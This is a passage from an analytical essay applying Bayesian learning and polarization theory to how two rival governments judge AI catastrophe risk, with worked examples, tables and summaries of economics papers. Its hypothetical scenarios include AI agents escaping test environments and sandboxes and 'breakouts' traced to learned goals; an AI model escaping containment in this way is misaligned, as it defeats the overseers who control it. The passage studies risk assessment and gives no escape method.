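Before the first incident, State 1 is 99.9 percent sure that the long-run share will land in one of its own two bands, which would tell it whether H is true. It also knows that State 2's bands don't overlap with its own, so it expects the record to surprise State 2 and leave it stuck at 2/3, while State 2 expects the reverse.

Both governments expect unlimited shared evidence to widen the gap between them, from 0.33 to an average of about 0.56. State 1 thinks there is a 1/3 chance that H is true, in which case the gap will be 1/3, and a 2/3 chance that H is false, in which case it will be 2/3. The average is 5/9, or about 0.56. State 2's calculation gives the same figure.

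The opposite happens when everyone knows what the evidence means. Liang presents a result by Navin Kartik, Frances Lee and Wing Suen (2021) showing that if the possible findings can then be ranked by how strongly they favor H, each side expects more information to pull the other toward its own view, on average. State 1 would expect State 2's probability to fall from 2/3 toward 1/3. A government that expects evidence to move the other side toward its view has a reason to propose waiting for more. In the example with slight doubt, State 1 expects no change in State 2's probability.

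A government can expect to learn from accidents without expecting the other government to end up agreeing with it. It only has to trust its own failure model to expect to learn, but to expect agreement it must also believe that the other government's failure model will lead to the right conclusion from the accident record.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a trading game to show that slight doubt about what evidence means can change behavior. An asset pays 1 if a certain claim is true and nothing otherwise. The buyer gives the claim a probability of 2/3 and the owner gives it 1/3. In the standard model, the buyer offers 1/3 at once, for an expected gain of 1/3, because later evidence will bring both to the same valuation and leave nothing to gain from trading. With slight doubt, the buyer waits. The buyer expects a 2/3 chance of learning that the asset will pay while the owner is still willing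 to sell for 1/3, so the expected gain from waiting is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

### Which small doubts do the damage

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in any standard model, even one in which the two governments expect exactly the same shares, it is possible to add doubts that shrink toward nothing while both governments remain nearly certain that their beliefs will end up a fixed distance apart. One way is to let the two expected shares approach each other and narrow the bands at the same rate, so that the bands never overlap. However, as the doubts shrink, each government's confidence that it will learn the truth approaches certainty, whatever form the doubts take.

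A theorem that *some* small doubts destroy agreement leaves open whether ordinary ones do. For a broad class of smooth doubts, the answer depends on the *tails* of the density, meaning how fast it falls away from the share a government expects. To see how, suppose State 1 now expects 60 percent of incidents to trace back to learned goals if H is true, and State 2 expects 90 percent. If H is false they expect 40 and 10 percent. Let H be true and State 1 be right, so the share is 0.60. That is 0.30 away from what State 2 expected if H were true, and 0.50 away from what it expected if H were false. State 2's likelihood ratio is therefore

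$$\frac{f(0.30\,m)}{f(0.50\,m)}$$

where f is the shape of its doubt and m measures its confidence. A larger m squeezes the doubt closer to the expected share.

If f has a fat, polynomial tail that falls off as 1/x², the ratio is (0.50/0.30)², or about 2.8, however large m becomes. Starting from a prior of one half, State 2 ends at 0.74 while State 1 is almost certain of H. If f has a thin, exponential tail that falls off as e^(−x), the ratio is e^(0.2m), which is about 7 when m is 10 and about 485 million when m is 100, so State 2 becomes almost certain of H as well. A surprising share is therefore strong evidence for whichever hypothesis is closer to it when tails are thin, but only weak evidence when they are fat, and more confidence beforehand doesn't make that weak evidence stronger.

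The normal distribution has thin tails, while the Pareto and t-distributions have fat ones. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails often come from uncertainty about a thin-tailed distribution. For example, if measurement errors are normal but their typical size is unknown, the result is a t-distribution. A government that knows how accurate its AI experts are could reasonably assume thin tails. Few governments know this, because the experts' predictions about how a race like this one ends have never been tested.

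### Should more of the same finding always raise the alarm?

In the worked example, State 1 becomes nearly certain of H if learned goals account for 70 percent of incidents, but its probability for H returns to 1/3 if they account for 72 percent. A critic could call this perverse, because more evidence of danger should never make a government less worried.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that people often reason this way, and sensibly. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. She would see three papers in it as a strong case for promoting someone and five as a stronger one, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons program, but residue in every building would suggest a faulty instrument. An AI investigator who blamed learned goals for ten breakouts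 out of ten would alarm many officials, but would lose their trust by blaming learned goals for every software crash in the country.

These cases show that beliefs can reasonably reverse at extreme frequencies, but they do less to justify a reversal between 70 and 72 percent. The better reply is another theorem, which assumes that each government's likelihood ratio for H never falls as the share rises. Small doubts can still prevent agreement under this assumption, but the conclusion is weaker. In the proof, State 2 expects State 1 to miss the truth only if H is true, and State 1 expects State 2 to miss it only if H is false. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, each government would put the chance of lasting disagreement at about 2/3, down from near certainty.

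The critic is right if the governments are certain about direction in a stronger sense. The 2006 version reports that agreement returns when both are sure that each finding is the more common one under the hypothesis it supports. Here, they would have to be sure that learned goals cause more than half of all incidents if H is true and fewer than half if it is false. The published paper also requires the two governments to consider similar ranges possible for those shares.

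The paper's appendix describes a case where two governments see the same evidence and become certain of opposite conclusions. Both are certain that learned goals cause at least 75 percent of incidents if H is true. If H is false, State 1 thinks learned goals could cause anything from 0 to 25 percent, with human error causing the rest, while State 2 is certain they cause at most 1 percent. Suppose the observed share is 24.5 percent. State 1 expected shares like this if H were false, so it becomes certain that H is false. State 2 thought this share impossible under either hypothesis, so it attributes the discrepancy to chance. By its calculation, chance produces 24.5 percent slightly more easily when the true share is 75 percent than when it is 1 percent, so State 2 becomes certain that H is true.

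### Are the doubts contrived?

The bands in the worked example have hard edges and are placed so that they just miss each other. Acemoglu and colleagues note that smoothing the edges would preserve the main result, but the hard edges still account for much of the size of the effect, as the tail formula shows. With expectations of 0.70 and 0.72 and a smooth density that falls off as 1/x², a share of 0.70 is 0.02 away from what State 2 expected if H were true and 0.42 away from what it expected if H were false. The likelihood ratio is 21², or 441, which would raise State 2's probability for H from one half to 0.998. In this smooth version, the final disagreement vanishes as the two expectations approach each other.

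A two-point difference in expectations is therefore harmless under many natural kinds of doubt, but a thirty-point difference can undo agreement if the tails are fat. The dispute between the misalignment and security accounts of the 2026 breakouts is closer to the thirty-point case. Small doubts also do little harm when the rivals share a failure model. If both states in the worked example had expected 0.70, with the same band and the same doubt, they would have expected to learn the truth together.

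The statistician Robert Berk proved that an observer's belief settles on whichever explanations fit the data best, but his theorem doesn't determine which of them is favored when several fit equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, proves that Bayesian updating often breaks such ties. It favors explanations that need fewer and less exact coincidences, whatever smooth prior the observer started with.

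Jin's example is a worker with a stalled career. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she may have ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. Both explanations fit her record perfectly, but the first requires only one exact value and the second requires two. Far more slight variations of the first explanation therefore fit her record almost as well, and she gradually comes to favor it. By the same logic, a government that sees few incidents would come to favor the view that the systems' goals are harmless over the view that the goals are dangerous and containment exactly offsets them.

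Comparing explanations by simplicity helps less in the worked example. Whether H is true or false, explaining a 70 percent share requires assuming a particular value for exactly one quantity, the rate at which learned goals cause incidents. The two explanations are therefore equally simple, and the choice between them still depends on the priors.

### Do infinite records matter to governments?

No government will ever see an endless series of incidents, but Acemoglu and colleagues also have a theorem for finite records. Suppose that two governments would eventually agree if they had no doubts about the findings. If their actual doubts are small enough, their views will probably become close after some number of incidents and stay close for as long as one likes, with any split coming only after that.

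A short record gives only a rough estimate of the long-run share. It is enough to tell 70 percent from 30 percent, and on that comparison the two governments agree. Their failure models conflict over whether the share is 70 or 72 percent, and telling those apart takes a long record. The table shows the worked example when exactly 70 percent of incidents trace back to learned goals. The last column shows what would happen if State 2 had expected 90 percent instead of 72.

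| Incidents seen | State 1: probability of H | State 2, expecting 0.72 | State 2, expecting 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| 60 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.667 |
| 15,000 | 1.000 | 0.88 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.667 |

When the two governments' expectations are two points apart, the split takes more than 10,000 incidents to appear, so for practical purposes they agree. When the expectations are twenty points apart, the governments agree after 20 incidents but disagree again by 60. Acemoglu and colleagues plot a version of their own example with doubts of one part in a thousand, in which expected disagreement begins to grow rapidly after about 30 observations.

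The objection about infinity therefore holds against the most striking form of the result, where nearly identical failure models lead to permanent disagreement. It fails when the failure models differ a lot, because a few dozen incidents are then enough to produce disagreement. In that case, early agreement may also be misleading. Two governments that had both reached 0.997 after 20 incidents would reasonably think the argument was over, but State 2 would then change its mind because further incidents discredited the failure model that had convinced it.

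### When the evidence arrives second-hand

The example so far assumes that both governments see every finding directly. In practice, officials often rely on summaries of summaries, and a little doubt about how reliable these are can have a similar effect. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies a chain of people who pass on a message, as in the children's game of telephone. Unlike State 1 and State 2, the observers in this model share the same prior.

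Suppose many independent sources each get a hint about H and report either "dangerous" or "safe". At each step, counting the source's own observation as the first, "safe" turns into "dangerous" with probability u, and "dangerous" turns into "safe" with probability v. After T steps, the share of messages that read "dangerous" is higher if H is true than if it is false, by

$$(1-u-v)^T$$

If u and v are both 0.1, after ten steps 55.4 percent of messages read "dangerous" if H is true, and 44.6 percent if it is false. A government that knows u and v exactly can still learn whether H is true from enough sources, but the number it needs grows about 87-fold with every ten additional steps.

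More sources don't solve the problem if a government doesn't know u and v exactly. If u were 0.124 and v were 0.076, 55.4 percent of messages would read "dangerous" even though H was false. A government that can't exclude those values can't be sure from the messages whether H is true. After twenty steps, the shares of "dangerous" messages when H is true and when it is false are 50.6 and 49.4 percent, and an error of a quarter of a percentage point in u and v is enough to mistake one for the other. As the chains lengthen, the amount a government with any smooth doubt about the ratio of u to v can learn approaches nothing, however many sources it has.

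Observers close to the sources can still learn, so people with the same prior end up disagreeing because some are closer than others. If American officials can question a company's engineers while Chinese officials read translated accounts of press reports, the two may draw different conclusions from the same breakout even if they share the same outlook. Jackson and colleagues suggest either reducing the noise or teaching people how much of it there is. Hearing the same news at several known distances from the source also helps, because the differences show how messages change along the way.

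Rivals might also try to remove the cause of their disagreement by exchanging their failure models along with their conclusions. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models this exchange in a network whose members average their neighbors' beliefs and their neighbors' views of what each hypothesis predicts, then update on what they see. The members are not fully Bayesian, since they revise their interpretations only through conversation and never check them against the data.

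The members always reach consensus on the hypothesis that best explains everyone's observations under the shared interpretation. But that interpretation comes mostly from the most influential members, and it may be wrong. If some members misread their own data, an influential member with an accurate reading can lead the whole group to the true hypothesis, but one with a bad reading can make the group confident in a false one. If everyone starts with an accurate reading of what the true hypothesis predicts, sharing interpretations can't improve the outcome and sometimes makes it worse. Two governments that adopted a common account of why AI incidents happen could come to agree about H this way and both be wrong.

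## How one accident can move two observers in opposite directions

The same incident can leave one government more worried and its rival less worried. If their beliefs end up further apart, this is called *polarization*. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013) proved in *Polarization and Ambiguity* that two observers who use Bayes' rule never polarize if they consider the same hypotheses possible and agree on how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. When the only question is whether a single hypothesis is true, two such observers give an incident the same likelihood ratio, so their probabilities move in the same direction.

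If two governments' beliefs move in opposite directions after the same incident, they must therefore be assigning it different likelihood ratios or departing from Bayes' rule. The ratios can differ even when both governments agree on every detail of how incidents happen.

### A second belief can reverse the evidence

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors reading the same cholesterol test. A high result is most likely if the patient has Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. Both doctors know this, but one thinks the patient's blood sugar is low and the other thinks it is high, so a high result makes each more confident that the patient has a different disease.

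The second factor has to affect the evidence other than through the hypothesis. If blood sugar only made one disease more common and had no effect on the test, the doctors would start from different probabilities but read the result the same way. Jern and colleagues simulated three arrangements in which a second factor can reverse the effect of the evidence, using randomly chosen probabilities. Pairs of observers moved apart in roughly 5 to 12 percent of trials.

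A contained AI incident can have this effect. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and its operators shut it down before it does any damage. What this says about H depends on whether safeguards or the systems' own behavior will decide how the race ends. If safeguards decide it, the survivable race is the one where they work, and working safeguards turn escapes into contained incidents. If behavior decides it, the doomed race is the one where systems keep trying to escape, and this was one more attempt. Suppose both governments accept these probabilities of a contained incident in any given year:

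| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards decide the outcome | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The systems' behavior decides it | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Both states also start with a probability of 0.5 for H. State 1 is 80 percent sure that safeguards are decisive, and State 2 is 80 percent sure that behavior is. State 1 assigns a contained incident a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 if H is true and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 if H is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.54. For State 2, the two probabilities are reversed, and the ratio is 1.86.

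| Contained incidents, one a year | State 1: probability of H | State 2: probability of H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Endless | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, used this kind of reasoning to explain an experiment about a false nuclear alarm that officials quickly caught. They call evidence *equivocal* if it supports a claim given one answer to a side question and counts against the claim given the other answer. They mainly want to explain why whole groups split along existing lines, so that the people who already think a technology is safe are also the ones who trust safeguards. In the table, the government that trusts safeguards is already the less worried one by the time of the second incident, because the first incident provided the same kind of evidence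 and reassured it.

On this account, experts who all know the same past incidents should be especially prone to polarize, because their different readings of those incidents have already divided them into camps. Unfamiliar evidence shouldn't polarize a group. A study of how officials behave under pressure might divide opinion, but people's reactions to it would have little to do with how they had read earlier breakouts.

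Benoît and Dubra also found that evidence can raise one observer's probability for a claim even when it counts against the claim on either answer to the side question. In their example, murders rise in two places that have just adopted the death penalty. This is less likely if the penalty deters murder, whatever the reason for adopting it. But it also suggests that places adopt the penalty because murders are already rising, and one observer has come to associate that pattern with deterrence. Her probability that the penalty deters murder rises from 50.1 to 50.2 percent, while another observer's falls from 47.9 to 47.7 percent. These shifts are tiny, and evidence of this kind can move two observers in opposite directions but cannot polarize a whole population.

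Benoît and Dubra show that more incidents would bring the governments back together in their own example, where each combination of answers predicts a different long-run record. Some groups may still move apart along the way. In the table above, more incidents never help, because "safeguards decide and H is false" and "behavior decides and H is true" both predict a contained incident in 60 percent of years. *Bayesian Polarization* proves that polarization can be permanent only when there is a failure of identification like this one.

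The same work shows that governments can move apart on both questions at once. With two yes-or-no questions, permanent divergence of this kind happens only if the evidence shows that the answers go together and nothing else. Suppose State 1 initially assigns probability 0.3 to H and 0.2 to behavior being decisive, State 2 assigns 0.7 and 0.8, and both treat the questions as unrelated. If they learn only that H is true exactly when behavior is decisive, State 1 falls to 0.10 on both questions and State 2 rises to 0.90 on both.

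Benoît and Dubra therefore suggest giving people information about the side question instead of more evidence on the main one. For the two governments, that might mean testing whether today's safeguards would work on much more capable systems.

Governments may also differ on the side question because each has private information about it. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) models a bet on whether two hidden quantities match. In a version with coins, where every hint is right 75 percent of the time, one observer gets a private hint that the first coin shows heads, and the other gets a private hint that it shows tails. Both give a match a probability of 0.5, since neither knows anything about the second coin. A public hint that the second coin shows heads then moves the first observer to 0.625 and the second to 0.375, and further public hints of heads move them toward 0.75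 and 0.25.

Whether containment holds likewise depends on how capable the systems are and how strong the containment is. If public incidents reveal only capability, and two governments each judge containment from secret inspections of their own laboratories, they can increasingly agree about capability while disagreeing more about H. In Andreoni and Mylovanov's model, disagreement eventually disappears if the public evidence covers both quantities, so incident reports would need to describe the containment as thoroughly as the escape.

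### Warnings from a rival

Governments learn of many incidents from a rival's reports. Suppose State 2 announces that one of its systems nearly escaped. If State 1 thinks such a warning has a probability of 0.9 when H is true and 0.3 when H is false, the likelihood ratio is 3, and its probability for H rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If State 1 thinks State 2 would issue the warning with probability 0.9 in either case, the ratio is 1 and the warning changes nothing. Silence wouldn't change anything either, because it has a probability of 0.1 in both cases.

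Suspicion is usually partial. In the middle column below, State 1 believes there is a 50% chance that State 2 is honest and a 50% chance that it is an alarmist that warns at the same rate regardless of the truth.

| Warnings in a row | State 1 trusts the source | State 1 half trusts it | State 1 distrusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
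| 4 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Endless | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Each warning is also evidence that the source is an alarmist, so the half-trusting government soon stops learning. If it assigns probability t to the source being honest, the combined likelihood ratio of any number of warnings can't exceed 1/(1 − t), which is 2 here. More reports would remove the suspicion only if H were false. An honest source would then warn just 30 percent of the time, less often than an alarmist would, so State 1 would learn both that the source was honest and that H was false. If H is true, an honest source warns as often as an alarmist, and no number of reports can distinguish them.

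Distrust of this kind leaves a government's probability for H unchanged. A government becomes *less* worried after a warning only if it thinks warnings are more likely when H is false. For example, if it thinks the probability of a warning is 0.6 when H is true and 0.9 when H is false, the likelihood ratio is 2/3, and its probability for H falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

General distrust of experts can polarize people more easily. In one of Jern and colleagues' models, studies mostly reach the right answer when the expert consensus is right, but are equally likely to support either side when it is wrong, because researchers lean toward what they already believe. Two people give a claim probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and each is 80 percent sure that the consensus is on the other side. They then read one study for the claim and one against. Each dismisses the study that contradicts their view as a product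 of the consensus, and their probabilities move to 0.88 and 0.12. If they kept reading studies split evenly between the two findings, their probabilities would approach 0.94 and 0.06, though a lopsided set of studies could still bring them together.

### Guesses that go into the file as facts

So far the governments have remembered everything they saw. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models an observer who has to interpret ambiguous evidence immediately and later remembers only the interpretation. An incident agency would be in this position if it had to file every breakout under "learned goals" or "human error" and its analysts later counted the files without rereading them.

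Their numerical example can be restated with accident reports. Of twelve reports, three clearly support H, two clearly count against it, five are ambiguous and two are uninformative. A clear report is twice as probable under the hypothesis it supports. State 1 starts with a probability of 0.25 for H, and State 2 starts with 0.75. If they set the ambiguous reports aside, they end at 0.40 and 0.86. If each counts every ambiguous report as clear support for whichever hypothesis it currently thinks more likely, they end at 0.02 and 0.995.

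More incidents can make this worse. Suppose H is true but State 1 doubts it, and half of the reports with any content are ambiguous. State 1 counts all the ambiguous reports as evidence against H, along with the third of the clear reports that are misleading. It therefore counts two-thirds of the reports against H, and its mistaken belief grows stronger as reports accumulate. When a third of the clear reports are misleading, this happens whenever more than a quarter of all reports with any content are ambiguous. Fryer and colleagues prove that two such observers can, with positive probability, become certain of opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In an earlier model, from 1999, Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag simply assumed that people sometimes misread evidence against their current view, and found that frequent misreading can make someone sure of a falsehood.

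An official who has to respond to an ambiguous breakout today does best to act on the likelier explanation, but it is a mistake to count that guess as evidence afterwards. A government that kept ambiguous reports marked as ambiguous would eventually learn the truth. Fryer and colleagues show that even a government that has to assign each report to one explanation can come close to the truth, if it is patient and assigns some of its early ambiguous reports at random.

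### When both failure models are wrong

A government can keep perfect records and still draw the wrong conclusion if its failure model is *misspecified*, meaning that it rules out the process that produces the incidents. Suppose investigators trace 30 percent of incidents to learned goals in the long run, a share that neither of two states considers possible. State 1 is certain that the share is 50 percent if H is true and 20 percent if H is false. State 2 is certain that it is 40 percent if H is true and 10 percent if H is false.

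| Incidents | Traced to learned goals | State 1: probability of H | State 2: probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.004 | 0.999998 |

After every incident, the two governments move in the same direction, raising their probabilities if the finding is learned goals and lowering them if it is human error. But State 1 expected more findings of learned goals than State 2 did, so it treats each one as weaker evidence, and over a long record this difference is enough to move their probabilities to opposite extremes. Someone who saw only their reactions to individual incidents would think they interpreted the evidence the same way.

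Berk's theorem, from 1966, predicts where each will finish. If the true share is ρ and a hypothesis predicts q, the misfit is

$$\rho \ln\frac{\rho}{q} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-q}$$

and belief goes to the hypothesis with the smaller misfit. For State 1 the misfit is 0.082 if H is true and 0.028 if it is false, so it ends up certain that H is false. For State 2 the figures are 0.022 and 0.154, so it ends up certain that H is true.

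More incidents deepen the disagreement unless someone checks the failure models against the record. After 100 incidents, State 1 believes the share is 20 percent but has observed 30 percent. If the true share were 20 percent, one that high would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. Applying Bayes' rule won't reveal this mismatch, because it only compares the hypotheses already being considered.

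The economists Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser derived general conditions under which observers with different misspecified models keep disagreeing. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii showed that people who learn partly by watching what others do can all become certain of something false if they are even slightly wrong about other people's tastes or attitudes to risk. A government could make this kind of mistake when it tries to infer its rival's view of H from the rival's decision to keep racing.

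Governments may also leave different things out of their models. Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, study people who deliberately use incomplete models because the world is too complex to model fully. Even after talking to each other, such people often don't reach a common belief, or the belief a correct model would give, unless their models have enough in common. Suppose State 1 records only how well each escaped system was contained, and State 2 records only how capable it was. If every escape so far involved a capable system in a weak sandbox, each state can fully explain the escapes from its own records. A capable system escaping from a strong sandbox would help separate the two explanations, but State 1's files would show only that a strong sandbox failed for no apparent reason. More incidents help only once each government starts recording what the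 other tracks.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Baliga and colleagues found that observers can polarize even when they agree about what the evidence means. Their observers are *ambiguity-averse*, which means they dislike being unsure of the probabilities and will accept a worse average result to reduce their exposure to that uncertainty.

Suppose each government must publish a forecast for H between 0 and 1, and its penalty is the square of its error. A forecast of 0.5 is a perfect hedge because the penalty is the same whether H is true or false. An investigation will produce one of three findings. The alarming finding has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false, the reassuring finding has a probability of 0.2 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false, and the neutral finding has a probability of 0.2 either way. State 2 starts at 0.8 and plans a forecast for each finding.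 With moderate ambiguity aversion (a coefficient of 1 in the paper's formula), its best plan is to forecast 0.63 after a neutral finding, well below 0.8.

When the neutral finding arrives, State 2 loses the chance of a different finding that might have corrected a mistake. It is now more exposed to being wrong, so if it still believed 0.8, it would want to hedge further and drop its forecast below 0.63. In the model, however, governments update in whatever way keeps their original plan the best one, so State 2's belief must rise to 0.83 to cancel the extra urge to hedge. By symmetry, a State 1 that started at 0.2 falls to 0.17. Under Bayes' rule, neither belief would have changed, because the finding was equally likely either way.

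Clear incidents would counteract this. Baliga and colleagues prove that the most alarming finding never lowers either government's belief and the most reassuring one never raises it, so polarization can follow only from findings in between. Their result applies to single findings, not to an endless record. Alexander Zimper and Alexander Ludwig's *On attitude polarization under Bayesian learning with non-additive beliefs* reaches a more pessimistic result, giving conditions under which observers can diverge no matter how much evidence they share. It models ambiguity differently, with beliefs that don't obey the usual rule for adding probabilities.

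### Is polarization a sign of bias?

The political scientist John Bullock argued in 2009 that disagreement alone doesn't prove bias, even when it persists as people learn. Benoît and Dubra report that he showed two unbiased people can polarize while estimating something that changes over time. Psychologists had long treated polarization as proof that people bend evidence to suit themselves.

For example, suppose the governments are estimating a safety margin, which is positive if containment is ahead of the systems' abilities and negative if it is behind. Both know that any lead, in either direction, grows by half each year. State 1 puts the margin at +1 and State 2 at −1, so for next year they expect +1.5 and −1.5. A report then estimates it at 0. If both give the report a fifth of the weight, they end up at +1.2 and −1.2. The report moved both estimates toward 0, but by less than a year's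 expected growth had moved them away from it. With yearly reports, the gap would start to shrink in the third year, because old estimates of a changing quantity go out of date and each new report therefore deserves more weight than the last.

It is much easier to show that polarization *could* be rational than to show that it is. Jern and colleagues say their reconstructions of famous experiments are only possibilities that the data don't rule out. Fryer and colleagues point out that no experiment can really refute Bayesian updating, because the subjects might hold a richer view of the world that makes their response correct. Any government could defend its response to an accident in the same way.

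The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that the usual rational models can't explain polarization that people see coming. A Bayesian's probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present one. In the example above, State 1 stands at 0.35 after one contained incident and thinks another next year has a probability of one half. Another contained incident would lower its figure to 0.26, and a year without one would raise it to 0.44, so the average is still 0.35. State 1 knows that its view will change but can't predict the direction. If its officials expected next year's news to leave them less worried on balance, they would be breaking the martingale rule, whatever they believed about safeguards and however much they distrusted the source.

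In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, also argues that people can polarize without being irrational, but he adds that the echo chambers polarization helps to create are often a problem for the group as a whole. Two governments could each respond defensibly to every incident and still judge the danger less well than if they could learn from each other.

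## How many accidents agreement would take

The merging theorems describe what happens with an infinitely long record of evidence, but governments see only a handful of serious accidents. Two governments that share a failure model and rule out no possibility may still disagree when they have to act, because the evidence arrives too slowly.

### One catastrophe in ten years or one in a hundred

Suppose both states think that AI catastrophes occur at random, on average either once every 10 years or once every 100 years. These are disasters that governments survive and can learn from, unlike the one in H, which they may not survive. State 1 gives the higher rate a probability of 0.1, and State 2 gives it 0.9.

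The chance of a year without a catastrophe is e^(−0.1), or 0.905, at the higher rate and e^(−0.01), or 0.990, at the lower one. A quiet year therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.91 for the higher rate. A catastrophe multiplies the odds by 10. After T years with k catastrophes, the combined ratio is

$$10^k \times e^{-0.09\,T}$$

State 2 starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the higher rate. Those odds must shrink by a factor of 81 to reach 9 to 1 against it, and that takes about 49 quiet years. A single catastrophe offsets the evidence from about 26 quiet years.

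| Years | No catastrophe: State 1 | No catastrophe: State 2 | One catastrophe: State 1 | One catastrophe: State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 75 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

After 25 years with one catastrophe, the probabilities of both states are almost exactly what they were at the start. Four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of 2026, would lower State 2's probability only from 0.90 to 0.86.

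### Why some questions take longer than others

The speed of learning depends on how different the two hypotheses' predictions are. If the true hypothesis gives an observation x the probability p(x) and the false one gives it q(x), each observation moves the log-odds toward the truth by an average of

$$D = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the *relative entropy* of the two predictions, the same quantity as the misfit in Berk's theorem. The number of observations a government needs is roughly the required change in its log-odds divided by D.

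Going from 9 to 1 on one side to 9 to 1 on the other is a distance of 4.39. In the catastrophe example, D is 0.067 a year if the lower rate is true, so covering that distance takes about 66 years on average. The earlier figure of 49 years assumed no catastrophes, but even at the lower rate there is a 39 percent chance of at least one in that time. If the higher rate is true, D is 0.140 a year, and covering the same distance in the other direction takes about 31 years. Governments would learn faster in that case, but only after about three catastrophes.

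Findings about causes can be much more informative. If investigators blame learned goals for 70 percent of incidents when H is true and 30 percent when it is false, 13 findings are enough on average. If the two figures are 70 and 72 percent, it takes about 4,500. Halving a small difference between two predictions roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

The same measure applies to governments whose failure models are wrong. *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows how quickly beliefs settle where Berk's theorem predicts they will. A government with a misspecified model can therefore become confident in a wrong answer about as fast as others become confident in the right one.

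### When the rate could be anything

Real governments can't assume that only two rates are possible. In *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017) asked how much data an observer needs when an event may be arbitrarily rare. Their example is a doctor choosing between routine surgery and a newly approved drug, either of which can occasionally cause a life-threatening complication.

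If a complication has probability p and the doctor reads about n patients, the expected number of complications in the record is np. For any percentage accuracy the doctor wants, there is a threshold N such that the estimate of p is very likely to be that accurate whenever np is at least N, however small p is. The best earlier result, by Diaconis and Freedman, required np to grow without limit as p shrank.

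An estimate based on k expected events is typically off by roughly 1/√k of the true rate. With four catastrophes, the estimate would typically be within about 50% of the true rate, and with a hundred, within about 10%. At an average of one catastrophe every 10 years, it would take about 40 years to observe four and 1,000 years to observe a hundred.

The theorem requires the prior density to behave like a power of p as p approaches zero. The density may fall to zero there, as p³ does, but not exponentially fast. Fudenberg and colleagues give a density proportional to e^(−1/p) as an example that fails this condition. An observer with this prior rules out no rate but considers very low rates extraordinarily unlikely, and the amount of data they need grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p. After 100 quiet years, this observer would still put the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at about 10 percent.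 An observer who began by treating all rates as equally likely would put it at about 1 percent. After 10,000 quiet years, the figures would be about 1 percent for the first observer and 0.01 percent for the second.

These two observers meet the absolute continuity condition, so the difference between their forecasts shrinks. But after a century, one still thinks the risk is ten times as large as the other does, which could easily justify a different policy.

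A second theorem in the same work is about comparing two rare risks. A doctor comparing how often two treatments cause a rare complication will very probably rank them correctly, or nearly so, if the expected number of complications in the record is large enough and a reasonable share of patients had each treatment. A government that wanted to know whether fast AI development is more dangerous than slow development would likewise need a record of both, but a race produces very little evidence about slow development.

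### Small incidents and near misses

Small incidents are much more common than catastrophes, so they could make learning much faster. Suppose both states believe that one AI incident in 100 grows into a catastrophe, whichever catastrophe rate is true. The two catastrophe rates then correspond to ten incidents a year and one a year. Counting incidents instead of catastrophes multiplies the relative entropy by 100, and if the lower rate is true, the average time to agreement falls from 66 years to about eight months.

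Small incidents speed up agreement only if both states accept that they are linked to catastrophes. Suppose State 1 thinks the two have unrelated causes, so it updates only on whether a catastrophe occurs. After a year with ten small incidents and no catastrophe, State 2 is almost certain of the higher catastrophe rate, while State 1's probability for that rate falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The gap between them widens from 0.80 to 0.91. If the year had one small incident instead of ten, State 2's probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.01, leaving it less worried than State 1.

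Someone who thinks that early accidents lead to lasting repairs would even reverse the link.

This is hard to settle with data, because nobody can measure how often small incidents grow into catastrophes without some catastrophes to count. Governments can test only the links between less severe incidents, such as whether minor breaches tend to precede serious ones.

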